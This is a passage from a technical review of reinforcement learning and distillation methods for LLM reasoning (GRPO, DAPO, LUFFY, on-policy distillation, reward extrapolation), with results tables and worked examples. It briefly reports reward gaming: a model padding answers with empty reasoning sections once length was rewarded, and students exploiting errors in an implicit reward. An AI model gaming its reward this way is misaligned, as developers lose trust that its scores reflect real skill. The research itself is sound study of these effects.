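*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards both kinds of group and samples more problems until the batch is full. This raised a model with 32 billion parameters from 42 to 50 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American school students. Plain GRPO had reached 30 per cent. The filter makes training more efficient, but the model still learns nothing from problems it never solves.

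### Why some recipes drop the KL penalty

GRPO originally included a KL penalty for departing from the starting model. DAPO removed it, arguing that the restriction is unnecessary because a model has to change a lot to learn long reasoning.

Long answers make this argument stronger. Suppose an 8,000-token answer diverges from the reference by 0.1 nats per token, or 800 nats in total. At β = 0.05, the weight Stiennon and colleagues used for short summaries, the penalty would be 40 points, while a right answer earns one. At β = 0.0001, the penalty would be 0.08 points.

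The penalty is also less necessary, because a correct answer is correct however strangely the model reached it. Developers can still create loopholes by adding other rewards. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), a model sometimes left its reasoning section empty. When the researchers added a reward for length, the model sometimes added more empty sections.

DAPO's results don't show how much removing the penalty helped, because its breakdown of the gains covers only the other changes. DAPO keeps another restriction, clipping, which limits how far each update can move the model from its previous version. With the usual limit of 20 per cent, a token's probability can rise from 0.01 to only about 0.012 in one update, but from 0.9 to almost 1. DAPO raised the upper limit to 28 per cent to let the probabilities of rare tokens rise further.

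*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns that a model trained without a KL penalty may drift into incoherent or irrelevant text. In the visual-spatial experiments, training easily collapsed without the penalty, and a weight of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. But some recent recipes omit the penalty, including *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in mathematics.

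### Whether the training goes beyond the base model

A model's score can rise because it has learned to solve new problems, or because it more reliably solves problems it could already solve occasionally. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two causes using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

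Suppose a cook knows ten recipes and each works one time in twenty. With 128 attempts at each, the cook will almost certainly succeed at all ten. A trained learner succeeds nine times in ten at six of the recipes and never at the other four. The learner's pass@1 is much higher than the cook's, at 54 per cent against 5, but its pass@128 is lower, at 60 per cent against nearly 100.

Yue and colleagues compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other researchers had trained with verifiable rewards. On six sets of maths problems, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva set, the largest base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The same happened with coding and with image-based maths problems, though the starting models for those tests had already had some fine-tuning.

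With enough attempts, a model may guess a numerical answer correctly. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems. In one set of school maths problems, the base model and the trained model each solved 25 such problems. The base model had at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of them, and the trained model for 23. Guessing is hardly possible in coding, because the program has to pass every test.

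The base models could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained models solved. Of the 30 AIME problems from 2024, a base model with 7 billion parameters solved 23, and the trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of coding problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of them.

Yue and colleagues also trained their own 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 maths problems, without a KL penalty. The table gives its scores as percentages.

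| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

By step 150, pass@1 on new problems had more than doubled, while pass@256 had hardly changed. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 on new problems by only 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4. Most of the late improvement was on the training problems, so the drop in pass@256 seems partly due to training too long on too few problems.

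The other five algorithms they tried gave similar results after a similar amount of training. One of them, Reinforce++, scored 69.7 per cent on pass@256 on new problems, slightly above the base model, so the decline isn't inevitable. DAPO had a slightly higher pass@1 than the others on the training problems, but needed three to six times as many samples per batch.

### Why coverage can fall

The exact solution from the beginning of the report would never reduce pass@k. When a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, it multiplies the odds of success on every problem by exp(1/β), which raises pass@k for every k on any problem the base model sometimes solves. The fall in coverage must come from differences between real training and this ideal. One likely cause is that a single network answers every problem, so a habit that helps on many problems can replace an unusual approach that one problem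 needs.

Training also makes the model's answers less varied. Yue and colleagues made the trained model choose its words more randomly, until its output was as varied as the base model's. This helped slightly, but the base model still did better at large k, so the lack of variety explains only part of the gap.

Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. A KL penalty preserved rare skills in Minecraft and StarCraft II, so it might have been expected to preserve coverage here too. Yue and colleagues do not explain the result.

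They do suggest why reasoning models differ from AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed human play without demonstrations. A language model has vastly more possible outputs than a Go program has moves, so it needs pretraining to find any reward. But an answer far from what pretraining taught will usually be nonsense and earn no reward, so training pushes the model back towards the kinds of answer it already gave.

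Pass@k cannot show that a model is unable to solve a problem. A model with a one-in-a-thousand success rate will fail all 256 attempts about 77 per cent of the time, so a fall in pass@256 may mean that some solutions became rarer rather than impossible. The fall also matters little to a user who asks once and can't check hundreds of answers, for whom the trained model is much better than its base model.

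*When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) provides a small piece of evidence. On a coding test, GRPO raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's pass@10 from 82.5 to 87.9 per cent, while fine-tuning left it at 82.4. Ten attempts may be too few to reach the point where the base model would overtake the GRPO-trained one. The paper still says that training on verifiable rewards can struggle when the model rarely produces useful solutions.

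### Longer training and reference resets

In May 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA argued in *ProRL* that prolonged reinforcement learning does expand what a model can solve. They reported gains on problems that the base model had failed. Two months later, the same team described this kind of training in *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025).

They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had already fine-tuned on solutions by its much larger model, DeepSeek-R1. They used GRPO, with DAPO's filter and a KL penalty of β = 0.0001, to train it on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, coding, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Training took about 16,000 GPU-hours over eight runs.

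Between some of the runs, the team reset the reference policy to a recent copy of the learner and cleared the optimiser's state, its record of recent updates. As a learner moves away from a fixed reference, the penalty makes up a growing part of the training objective and the learner improves more slowly. A reset brings the penalty back to zero. When the team extended the first run without a reset, the learner's scores on coding problems suddenly fell, and a reset restored progress.

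The final model's average score on a single attempt was 14.7 points higher than the starting model's in mathematics (15.7 in another part of the report), 13.9 points higher in coding and 54.8 points higher on logic puzzles. These are large improvements on a model that was a student of DeepSeek-R1, but the report doesn't compare the two models at large k or give scores for DeepSeek-R1.

The puzzle result also overstates the improvement in reasoning. The starting model kept putting its answers in the wrong format, so it scored badly even on simple arithmetic. A model that always uses the wrong format will fail at any k, so learning the right format can look like gaining a new ability. On several of the harder puzzle types, Liu and colleagues say the trained model often made no meaningful progress. They think it lacked the necessary reasoning skills or background knowledge, and suggest more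 fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

It is hard to tell how much the resets contributed. Between runs, the team also added new training data, penalised answers that didn't end properly, doubled the number of answers per problem and later allowed longer answers. The resets also changed both the reference and the optimiser.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* resets the reference to keep the learner where its reward model is accurate. That reason doesn't apply when the reward checks the answer. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has another reason, which still applies here. It trains models to write shorter answers and regularly updates the reference so that the model doesn't suddenly learn to stop early and forget how to reason.

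Liu and colleagues disagree with DAPO about the KL penalty. They say arguments for removing it are often about base models, which have to change a lot before they can reason at length. Their starting model could already do so, and they found that a small penalty kept its answers varied and its training stable. The contrast with Yue and colleagues' KL result is harder to explain, because either the ten times smaller penalty weight or the different starting model might be responsible.

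### Adding a teacher's solution to the group

Yue and colleagues found that a clearer way to widen a model's coverage is to fine-tune it on a teacher's solutions. A model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every k they tested. The teacher's solutions contained approaches that the student would hardly ever have found by itself.

*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces LUFFY, a method that adds a teacher's solutions to GRPO. LUFFY puts one correct solution by DeepSeek-R1 in each group with seven of the student's own. It computes advantages over all eight, without dividing by the standard deviation.

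| Student's right answers, out of 7 | Advantage of the teacher's solution | Advantage of a right student answer | Advantage of a wrong student answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.875 | – | −0.125 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 6 | 0.125 | 0.125 | −0.875 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | – |

When the student fails every attempt in a group, it now gets a strong signal to imitate the teacher. As the student improves on a problem, the imitation fades, and it stops once all seven answers are right. LUFFY fades the teacher's influence separately for each problem, whereas kickstarting needed a schedule, which it applied to every situation at once.

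### Importance weights and rare tokens

GRPO assumes that the student wrote the answers it learns from. To correct for text from another source, the standard method is to multiply each token's contribution by an importance weight:

student's probability for the token / teacher's probability for the token

Yan and colleagues set the teacher's probability to 1, so the weight is the student's probability. This lets them use existing solutions without running the teacher again, and avoids problems when the two models divide text into different tokens.

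If the student gives a token in the teacher's solution a probability of 0.01, the update for that token shrinks to a hundredth of its size. But such tokens may be the ones the student most needs to learn. In practice, the student quickly reinforced the parts it already found likely, ignored the rest and stopped exploring.

To prevent this, LUFFY replaces the weight x with

f(x) = x / (x + 0.1)

The table compares how strongly three methods raise the student's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) for a token in the teacher's solution. The figures follow from the formulas and assume an advantage of 1.

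| Student's probability for the token | Behaviour cloning | Importance weight | LUFFY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

Cloning updates the student most on the tokens to which it gives the lowest probability, whereas LUFFY updates it most on tokens with a probability of about 8 per cent, and only slightly on those with a probability near zero. The student therefore learns mainly from steps that are unusual for it but that it might still produce. Yan and colleagues tried five values for the constant, and 0.1 worked best.

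### What the teacher's solutions added

Yan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model on about 45,000 problems, without a KL penalty. The table gives average scores in per cent on six maths benchmarks and on three science and general-knowledge benchmarks.

| Training | Mathematics | Other subjects | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 19.0 | 15.4 | – |
| Reward only | 45.5 | 57.3 | – |
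| Fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions | 44.1 | 47.5 | 192 |
| Reward and fine-tuning together | 40.1 | 46.0 | 1,064 |
| Fine-tuning, then reward | 48.2 | 44.8 | 1,040 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 | 616 |
| LUFFY, trained for longer | 50.4 | 61.8 | 1,040 |

LUFFY beat reward-only training by 4.6 points in mathematics and 0.5 in other subjects. The paper's headline gain of 6.4 points is over the best earlier model, which was trained on different data, so 4.6 is the fairer figure. LUFFY's longer run did better in other subjects, but the reward-only model did not get the same extra training.

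The teacher's solutions did not help by themselves. With importance weights but no shaping, the student scored 44.4 in mathematics, slightly less than with reward alone. Shaping raised this to 47.8, and removing the clipping limit on the student's own answers produced the rest of the gain. Neither change helped when the group contained no teacher's solution.

LUFFY helped most clearly on problems that were too hard for the student. Yan and colleagues trained another model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, on problems for which DeepSeek-R1's solutions were up to 4,000 tokens long. The model's rewards fell to zero when it trained on reward alone, because it hardly ever produced a right answer to reinforce, but rose steadily when it trained with LUFFY.

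They don't report DeepSeek-R1's score on any of the benchmarks, so the results don't show how close the student came to its teacher. They also kept only problems the teacher solved correctly, so the teacher's solutions never showed the student how to solve a problem the teacher could not.

### Fine-tuning first, or giving only the opening

Fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions and then training on reward resembles LOKI. This method came second in mathematics, 1.9 points behind LUFFY, but it was 13 points behind in other subjects and took about 70 per cent more computing time. Much of that time was spent generating long answers, because fine-tuning had taught the student to copy the length of the teacher's solutions as well as their reasoning. On the maths benchmarks, the model that was only fine-tuned averaged 4,646 tokens per answer, compared with LUFFY's 2,832.

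Adding a fine-tuning loss throughout reward training did worst, even though it used the same teacher and reward. It pushed the student to copy the teacher on every problem, including those it could already solve in its own way. The student's answers eventually became longer than the teacher's.

Whether fine-tuning alone beats reward alone depends on the test. In *When to Follow the Teacher*, training on reward alone with GRPO scored 71.8 per cent on new problems from the same collection as the training data, against 68.0 for fine-tuning alone. Fine-tuning did better on three maths competitions, by 1.0 to 2.1 points.

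Another option is to give the student only the beginning of a solution and let it write the rest. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) applies this to hard problems, using openings that the student would be very unlikely to write itself. Suppose a student solves a problem one time in a thousand from the start, but one time in ten when given the first half of the solution. The chance that a group of eight attempts contains a right answer then rises from under 1 per cent to 57 per cent. The block-stacking arm benefited in the same way when some of its attempts began partway through a demonstration.

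The student writes the part that earns the reward, so this part needs no correction for another writer's probabilities. But the student doesn't practise finding the opening, which it must do when nobody supplies one. LOLS avoided a similar problem by letting the learner act first during training. A student that practises from supplied openings therefore also needs to practise on whole problems, unless learning to finish solutions happens to help it start them.

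## Pushing a student past its teacher without an outside reward

LUFFY's student learns from solutions that its teacher wrote and a program checked. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own solutions, which aren't checked, and the teacher only computes how likely it would have been to write each token. A student that matches its teacher's probabilities exactly will be exactly as good as its teacher. Yang and colleagues changed the objective so that the student goes further than its teacher in the direction the teacher had moved from an earlier model.

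### Scoring every token the student writes

On-policy distillation usually works as follows.

1. The student writes an answer to a problem.
2. The teacher reads the answer and computes its own probability for each token, given the text before it.
3. Each token gets an advantage of log(teacher's probability / student's probability).
4. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

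If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.5, the advantage is 0.92. If the teacher gives it 0.01 instead, the advantage is −3.0. The average advantage over the tokens the student might write is minus the reverse KL divergence from student to teacher, so raising this average moves the student closer to the teacher.

GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong, but here every token of every answer gets a score. The method requires access to the teacher's probabilities, though, and a teacher that divides text into the same tokens, as Ding and Zhang (2026) point out in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*

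As in kickstarting, most implementations count only the mismatch at each token and ignore how that token affects what the student writes next.

### Rewriting distillation as a reward with a penalty

On-policy distillation minimises KL(π ‖ T), where π is the student and T the teacher. For complete answers y, that means maximising

Σ π(y) · [ log T(y) − log π(y) ]

Now take any third policy π₀, and add and subtract log π₀(y) inside the brackets:

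Σ π(y) · log( T(y) / π₀(y) ) − Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

The second sum is KL(π ‖ π₀). The first is the expected value of log(T/π₀), and this log-ratio is positive for answers the teacher gives more often than π₀ does. Distillation is therefore the penalised objective from the beginning of the report, with log(T/π₀) as the reward and β = 1. The choice of π₀ doesn't matter, because π₀ cancels when the two terms have equal weight.

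Yang and colleagues multiply the reward by a factor λ, which is the same as setting β to 1/λ. The exact solution is then

q(y) ∝ T(y) × ( T(y) / π₀(y) )^(λ − 1)

*When and Where to Trust the Teacher* (2026) gives the same optimum. The student stays at the reference when λ = 0 and matches the teacher when λ = 1. When λ is above 1, the student goes past the teacher, which Yang and colleagues call reward extrapolation.

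The table gives the student's probability of a right answer at the optimum for two teachers, assuming each answer is either right or wrong. The first teacher improved on the reference, and the second got worse.

| λ | Teacher moved from 0.20 to 0.60 | Teacher moved from 0.40 to 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the reference) | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| 1 (the teacher) | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 1.25 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
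| 1.5 | 0.79 | 0.26 |

The first teacher's odds of being right are 1.5 to 1, six times the reference's. Setting λ to 1.25 multiplies the teacher's odds by 6^0.25, or about 1.57, which gives the student odds of 2.35 to 1 and a probability of 0.70. The formula exaggerates the change from reference to teacher regardless of which answer is right, so a student of the second teacher ends up worse than both that teacher and the reference.

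The change is most likely to be an improvement if the teacher was trained from the reference on a correct reward. If the teacher is the exact optimum for a reward r and KL penalty weight β, log(T/π₀) equals r/β minus a constant. The student's optimum is then the policy the teacher would have reached with a penalty weight of β/λ. At λ = 1.25, that penalty is 20 per cent weaker than the teacher's. In effect, extrapolation continues the teacher's training without using the reward again. This is only approximate for the teachers in the paper, because Yang and colleagues trained them without a KL penalty.

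For a single token, the advantage becomes

log( T / π ) + (λ − 1) × log( T / π₀ )

(In the paper, both terms have the opposite sign, as they would in a loss.) Suppose the student has caught up with the teacher on some token, so both give it a probability of 0.5, while the reference gave it 0.1. The first term is now zero, but at λ = 1.25 the second is still 0.40, so training keeps making the token more likely.

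### Results with a teacher of the same size

Yang and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, with its long-reasoning mode switched off. They made two teachers by training one copy with GRPO on maths problems and another on coding problems. The original model served as both the student and the reference. The table gives average percentage scores on four maths competitions and three coding tests.

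| Model | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Teacher for that subject | 46.0 | 61.2 |
| Plain distillation (λ = 1) | 46.5 | 60.8 |
| Extrapolation (λ = 1.25) | 48.0 | 62.1 |
| Maths teacher after 100 more steps of reward training | 46.9 | – |

Plain distillation reproduced the teachers almost exactly, including the length of their answers. With extrapolation, the student beat its maths teacher by 2.0 points and its coding teacher by 0.9. The student trained for 50 distillation steps, while the maths teacher gained less than half as much from 100 more steps of its own training. Both used 1,024 answers per step, but the learning rate for distillation was ten times higher, so the step counts aren't a fair measure of efficiency. Yang and colleagues also chose λ = 1.25 after seeing results on the same tests, and they give no error ranges for gains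 of a point or two.

Training the teachers for longer left the student less room to improve on them. With teachers trained for 1,200 steps, instead of 500 in mathematics and 300 in coding, the extrapolated student beat its maths teacher by only 0.3 points (52.2 against 51.9) and its coding teacher by 1.2. The smaller lead in mathematics would be expected if extrapolation partly completes a teacher's unfinished training. The longer-trained maths teacher also scored well above the student that had extrapolated from the earlier one, so more training on the real reward helped more than extrapolation did.

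At λ = 1.5, training could become unstable and scores fell. Yang and colleagues suggest that the student was exploiting errors in the implicit reward by favouring tokens whose probability under the teacher was, for no good reason, far higher than under the reference. The formula gives the same effect if the first example has a third, nonsensical answer, which the reference gives once in a million attempts and the teacher once in a thousand. The student gives that answer 0.5 per cent of the time at λ = 1.25, 2.3 per cent at 1.5 and a third of the time at 2. This is overoptimisation again, with the teacher in place of a reward model. The extrapolated students also wrote longer and longer answers, perhaps because the implicit reward tends to be higher for longer answers.

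### Merging specialist teachers

Distillation can also combine several teachers, each used for problems in its own subject. When Yang and colleagues trained one student on both of their specialists with λ = 1.25, it scored 47.7 in mathematics and 62.0 in coding, beating each specialist in its own subject. Plain distillation gave 46.4 and 60.6, slightly below the coding specialist in coding. Fine-tuning on the specialists' own answers produced a student worse than either specialist. Averaging the specialists' parameters and then extrapolating from the original model's parameters did best in coding, at 62.6, but lost a point in mathematics.

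Developers of several released models use plain distillation in this way. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate specialists for subjects such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, using fine-tuning and then GRPO, and merging them into one model by on-policy distillation. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists, *Motif 3* (2026) seven and the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) five. The Solar Open 2 developers used the KL divergence from the specialists as the only objective, and the Motif 3 developers turned off answer checking for this stage.

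The teams differ on how much of the teacher's output to use. Motif 3's developers used only the teacher's probability for each token the student wrote. DeepSeek compared the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that DeepSeek did this because estimates from single tokens were noisy and could make training unstable. A student can also lose skills that none of the specialists has. For those skills, Nemotron 3 Ultra's developers used an earlier version of the student as an additional teacher, according to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026).

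At λ = 1, the student can at best match its specialist in each subject, so these mergers are meant to preserve the specialists' skills rather than improve on them. The merged model can still be more useful than any one specialist because it combines their skills. It is unclear whether merging requires on-policy distillation. The KAT-Coder team rejected parameter averaging because improving one skill often damaged another. But *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a comparison in which well-tuned distillation on fixed text did as well as on-policy distillation, and merging parameters recovered most of the gains.

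### Larger teachers

Yang and colleagues also used a teacher with 30 billion parameters, which averaged 59.7 on the maths competitions. None of the students came close to that score.

| Student | Before | Fine-tuned on the teacher's answers | Plain distillation | λ = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 8.8 | 13.5 | 23.1 | 25.4 |
| 4 billion parameters | 15.4 | 35.1 | 42.6 | 45.3 |

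Extrapolation beat plain distillation by more than 2 points, but the 4-billion-parameter student still scored 14.4 points below its teacher. It also scored below the 48.0 that the same model reached with the teacher of its own size, although that teacher was 13.7 points weaker than the large one.

One difficulty is the choice of reference. Yang and colleagues used the untrained student, so the ratio of teacher to reference reflected both what the teacher had learned from its reward and every other difference between a large model and a small one. They argue that the teacher from before its reward training is a better reference. They couldn't get that version of the large teacher, so they tested the idea with their 4-billion-parameter specialists and a 1.7-billion-parameter student. The change consistently improved the results, but it takes more compute because a larger reference has to process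 every answer.

### Two earlier routes past a demonstrator

Researchers had looked for ways past a demonstrator without a given reward before language models made the teacher's probabilities available. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, introduced D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation). It infers a reward by making the demonstrator's behaviour worse on purpose:

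1. Clone the demonstrator.
2. Run the clone with increasing amounts of random noise in its actions.
3. Assume that attempts with less noise are better, and train a reward model to give them higher scores. The loss is the one that Stiennon and colleagues used for human comparisons.
4. Train a policy on that reward with reinforcement learning.

If random slips make a cook's soufflés flatter, the reward model learns to give taller soufflés a higher reward, and reinforcement learning can then produce soufflés taller than any the cook made. Brown and colleagues report that D-REX could significantly outperform the demonstrator on simulated robot tasks and Atari games.

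They also prove a condition under which a learner is certain to do better than its demonstrator:

best possible score − demonstrator's score > d + 2e / (1 − γ)

Here e is the largest error in the learned reward for any situation, γ is the discount per step, and d measures how far the learner's behaviour remains from the best policy's. Suppose each step can earn up to 1 point and γ is 0.99, so a perfect policy scores 100. If e is 0.05 and the learner optimises almost perfectly, the condition holds for any demonstrator that scores less than about 90. A better demonstrator leaves less room for error. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and checking it requires knowing the true reward.

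D-REX goes wrong when the demonstrator makes a consistent mistake. If the cook always opens the oven door too early, random noise will make the clone do so less often. The reward model will then associate opening the door early with better attempts and reward it.

The other route needs no reward model. In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a model to imitate transcripts of chess games, and found that it could sometimes play better than all the players in the data. It did so at a low sampling temperature, which makes a model choose its most likely moves more often. Suppose ten cooks each do the right thing at some step 60 per cent of the time, and otherwise each makes a different mistake. A clone of all ten gives the right action a probability of 0.6 and each mistake only 0.04, so if it always takes the most likely action, it will never make any of these mistakes. This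 is also how the clones of weak chess players that Jacob and colleagues describe beat the people they imitated. But the cooks' clone will still copy a mistake that all ten make, such as opening the oven door too early.

Low-temperature sampling is also a special case of the formula for λ. If the reference chooses every action with equal probability, π₀ is constant and q is proportional to T^λ, which is the same as sampling from T at temperature 1/λ. Both earlier routes therefore push the learner away from random behaviour, on the assumption that the demonstrator differs from it mostly for good reasons. Yang and colleagues instead push the learner away from an earlier model. That can correct a consistent mistake, provided the teacher's reward training had already begun to correct it.

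### Whether the teacher has to be right

If distillation works by passing on what the teacher learned from its reward, one might expect it to matter whether the teacher can solve the training problems. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this with plain distillation in *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*. They gave each student two teachers and two sets of 7,000 problems, one that both teachers had solved and one that both had failed. One of the teachers was the maths specialist from a different group, the one that proposed extrapolation. The table gives the change in the student's average score on six maths competitions.

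| Student and teacher | Teachers solved every problem | Teachers failed every problem |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, with the 4-billion-parameter maths specialist | +13.4 | +13.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, with an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model | +0.2 | +1.2 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, with a reward-trained model of the same size | +4.4 | +6.1 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, with an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model | −0.6 | 0.0 |

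Whether a teacher solved a problem correctly made little difference, perhaps because a teacher that fails a problem may still be able to correct parts of the student's work. Each teacher also had only one attempt at each problem, so it could probably have solved some of those it failed. The choice of teacher made a large difference. The two successful teachers had extra reward training, while the larger, ordinary ones came from the same training recipe as the students. This fits the idea that the student learns from the change that reward training made.

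Yang, Tang and colleagues think the student learns where to keep several lines of reasoning open, as well as which ones to consider. To separate the two, they built an artificial teacher for R1-Distill-1.5B that ranked tokens as the student did but matched the reward-trained teacher's uncertainty at each point. Training with this teacher improved the student by 2.2 points after 100 steps, compared with 4.8 with the real teacher. So nearly half of the gain could come from the pattern of uncertainty alone.

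The student also seems to learn little that it could not already do. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) repeated the kind of test that Yue and colleagues had used on reward training. With a reward-trained teacher, their 1.5-billion-parameter student rose from 20.9 to 37.1 per cent on recent AIME problems, while the teacher scored 39.3. With 256 attempts per problem, the trained student's advantage over the untrained one disappeared. They then gave the untrained student up to 1,024 attempts at the few problems that only the trained student had solved, and read the solutions by hand. This left no problem that only the trained student could validly solve.

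### When the teacher's scores mislead

A teacher may judge text less reliably when it differs from the teacher's own. In another of Cui and colleagues' experiments, a 4-billion-parameter teacher trained a 1.7-billion-parameter base model. The student's accuracy rose from 0.2 to 5.4 per cent, but 99.4 per cent of its answers reached the length limit and 38 per cent were severely repetitive. The teacher's own answers were never severely repetitive and rarely too long, yet it gave high scores to long, repetitive text that the student had written, much as Mixtral predicted more silence after several empty messages. With the same teacher, leaving out answers that reached the limit raised the student's average accuracy by about 3 points. Fine-tuning the student first also helped.

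In *Scaling Reasoning Efficiently via Relaxed On-Policy Distillation*, Ko, Abdali and colleagues (2026) describe a student that got worse after learning from a much better teacher. The student averaged 44.4 per cent on six maths tests, and the teacher, from a different family of models, averaged 64.5. Plain distillation from this teacher lowered the student's average to 35.1. A teacher that suited the student better, and averaged 72.5, raised the student's average to 54.4.

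Ko and colleagues trace such failures to a few tokens to which the teacher assigns almost no probability. The logarithm of that probability has no lower limit, so these tokens get enormous negative advantages. They estimate that the 1 per cent of tokens with the most negative advantages accounted for more than 95 per cent of the size of the early updates. They limited how negative an advantage could be and concentrated training on the tokens where the student was uncertain. The student then reached 47.0 with the unsuitable teacher, slightly above its starting score, and 57.1 with the suitable one. Both students still finished well below their teachers.

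### Similar gains without a teacher

Ding and Zhang question whether the student needs the teacher's information at all. For each of 500 problems, they took one right and one wrong answer from a 1.7-billion-parameter student and looked at the advantages that teachers of different sizes gave to the tokens of the final answer. A 4-billion-parameter teacher gave a negative advantage to 20 per cent of the right answers and a positive one to 41 per cent of the wrong ones. The largest teacher, with 235 billion parameters, gave negative advantages to 98 per cent of the right answers and 97 per cent of the wrong ones. Yet training only on answers with such misleading scores worked about as well as training only on the others.

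They then removed the teacher. The student wrote answers as before, and they gave a fixed advantage of −0.5 to the 20% of its tokens to which it had assigned the lowest probability. On AIME 2024, this matched distillation from the 4-billion-parameter teacher. Penalizing unlikely tokens shifts probability to likelier ones, so the student makes fewer random slips, as a clone does when sampled at a low temperature. A fixed positive advantage made the student collapse into garbled text.

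A refined version, which gives a larger negative advantage where the student is more uncertain, did much better than distillation. The table shows average percentage scores on three maths competitions.

| Training of the 1.7-billion-parameter model | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 9.6 |
| Distillation from the 4-billion-parameter teacher | 22.2 |
| GRPO, with checked answers | 24.8 |
| Refined negative advantages, no teacher or reward | 35.8 |
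| None, but with long reasoning switched on | 35.2 |

The last row makes the result less surprising. The model could already reason at length, but the experimenters had switched that mode off. Training without a teacher raised its score about as much as turning the mode back on would have. With the mode on, the same training still added 5.5 points, so it did more than restore a disabled skill. Yang and colleagues' student also had its long-reasoning mode switched off, so some of its rise from 15.4 to 48.0 may have come from recovering that skill.

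These experiments used plain distillation, so they are better evidence of how a student approaches its teacher than of how it surpasses one. Suppressing unlikely tokens might produce some of the 1.5 points that extrapolation added in mathematics. However, Yang and colleagues found that their extrapolated student's next-token predictions were less certain during training than those of the plainly distilled student, which is evidence against simple sharpening. A direct test would be to extrapolate from a teacher whose change from the reference model carried no useful information and check whether the student still improved.

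## Following the teacher only where it helps the student succeed

On-policy distillation scores the student's answers only by the teacher's probabilities, so a wrong answer can score well if the teacher would have been likely to write it. An obvious remedy is to add a reward for right answers. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *KDRL*, did this by maximising

GRPO objective − β × KL(student ‖ teacher)

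with both terms computed on answers that the student wrote. The penalty has the same form as AlphaStar's, but AlphaStar's reference was the learner's own starting point. Here the reference is a stronger model, so the penalty pulls the student towards it.

Their student had 1.5 billion parameters and their teacher 7 billion. The table gives scores in per cent.

| Training | AIME 2024 | Average of six maths tests |
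|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8 | 51.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 33.5 | 51.5 |
| Reward only (GRPO) | 38.3 | 54.6 |
| Distillation only | 41.0 | 56.1 |
| Both, constant β | 42.1 | 56.8 |
| Both, decreasing β | 42.9 | 57.2 |
| The teacher itself | 69.8 | 72.5 |

Using both signals worked better than using either alone, but the average gain over distillation was only 0.7 to 1.1 points. Every student stayed at least 15 points below the teacher.

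At β = 0.005, the student's answers quickly grew so long that many hit the length limit, while at 0.001 the student made less use of the teacher. The best run started at 0.005 and gradually lowered β to 0.001. Kickstarting's best schedules also gradually reduced imitation, but all the way to zero.

Xu and colleagues point out that the reward and the distillation term can conflict. When the student solves a problem in its own way, the reward reinforces the answer, but the distillation term still penalises every token the teacher would have been less likely to write. *Reinforcement-aware Knowledge Distillation for LLM Reasoning* also warns that the KL term can compete with the reward, so developers have to balance them carefully. When Xu and colleagues turned off distillation for correct answers, accuracy stayed about the same and the answers became shorter. Turning it off for the whole group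 whenever one answer was correct worked less well, probably because the student learned too little from the teacher.

### Why a small step towards a better teacher can hurt

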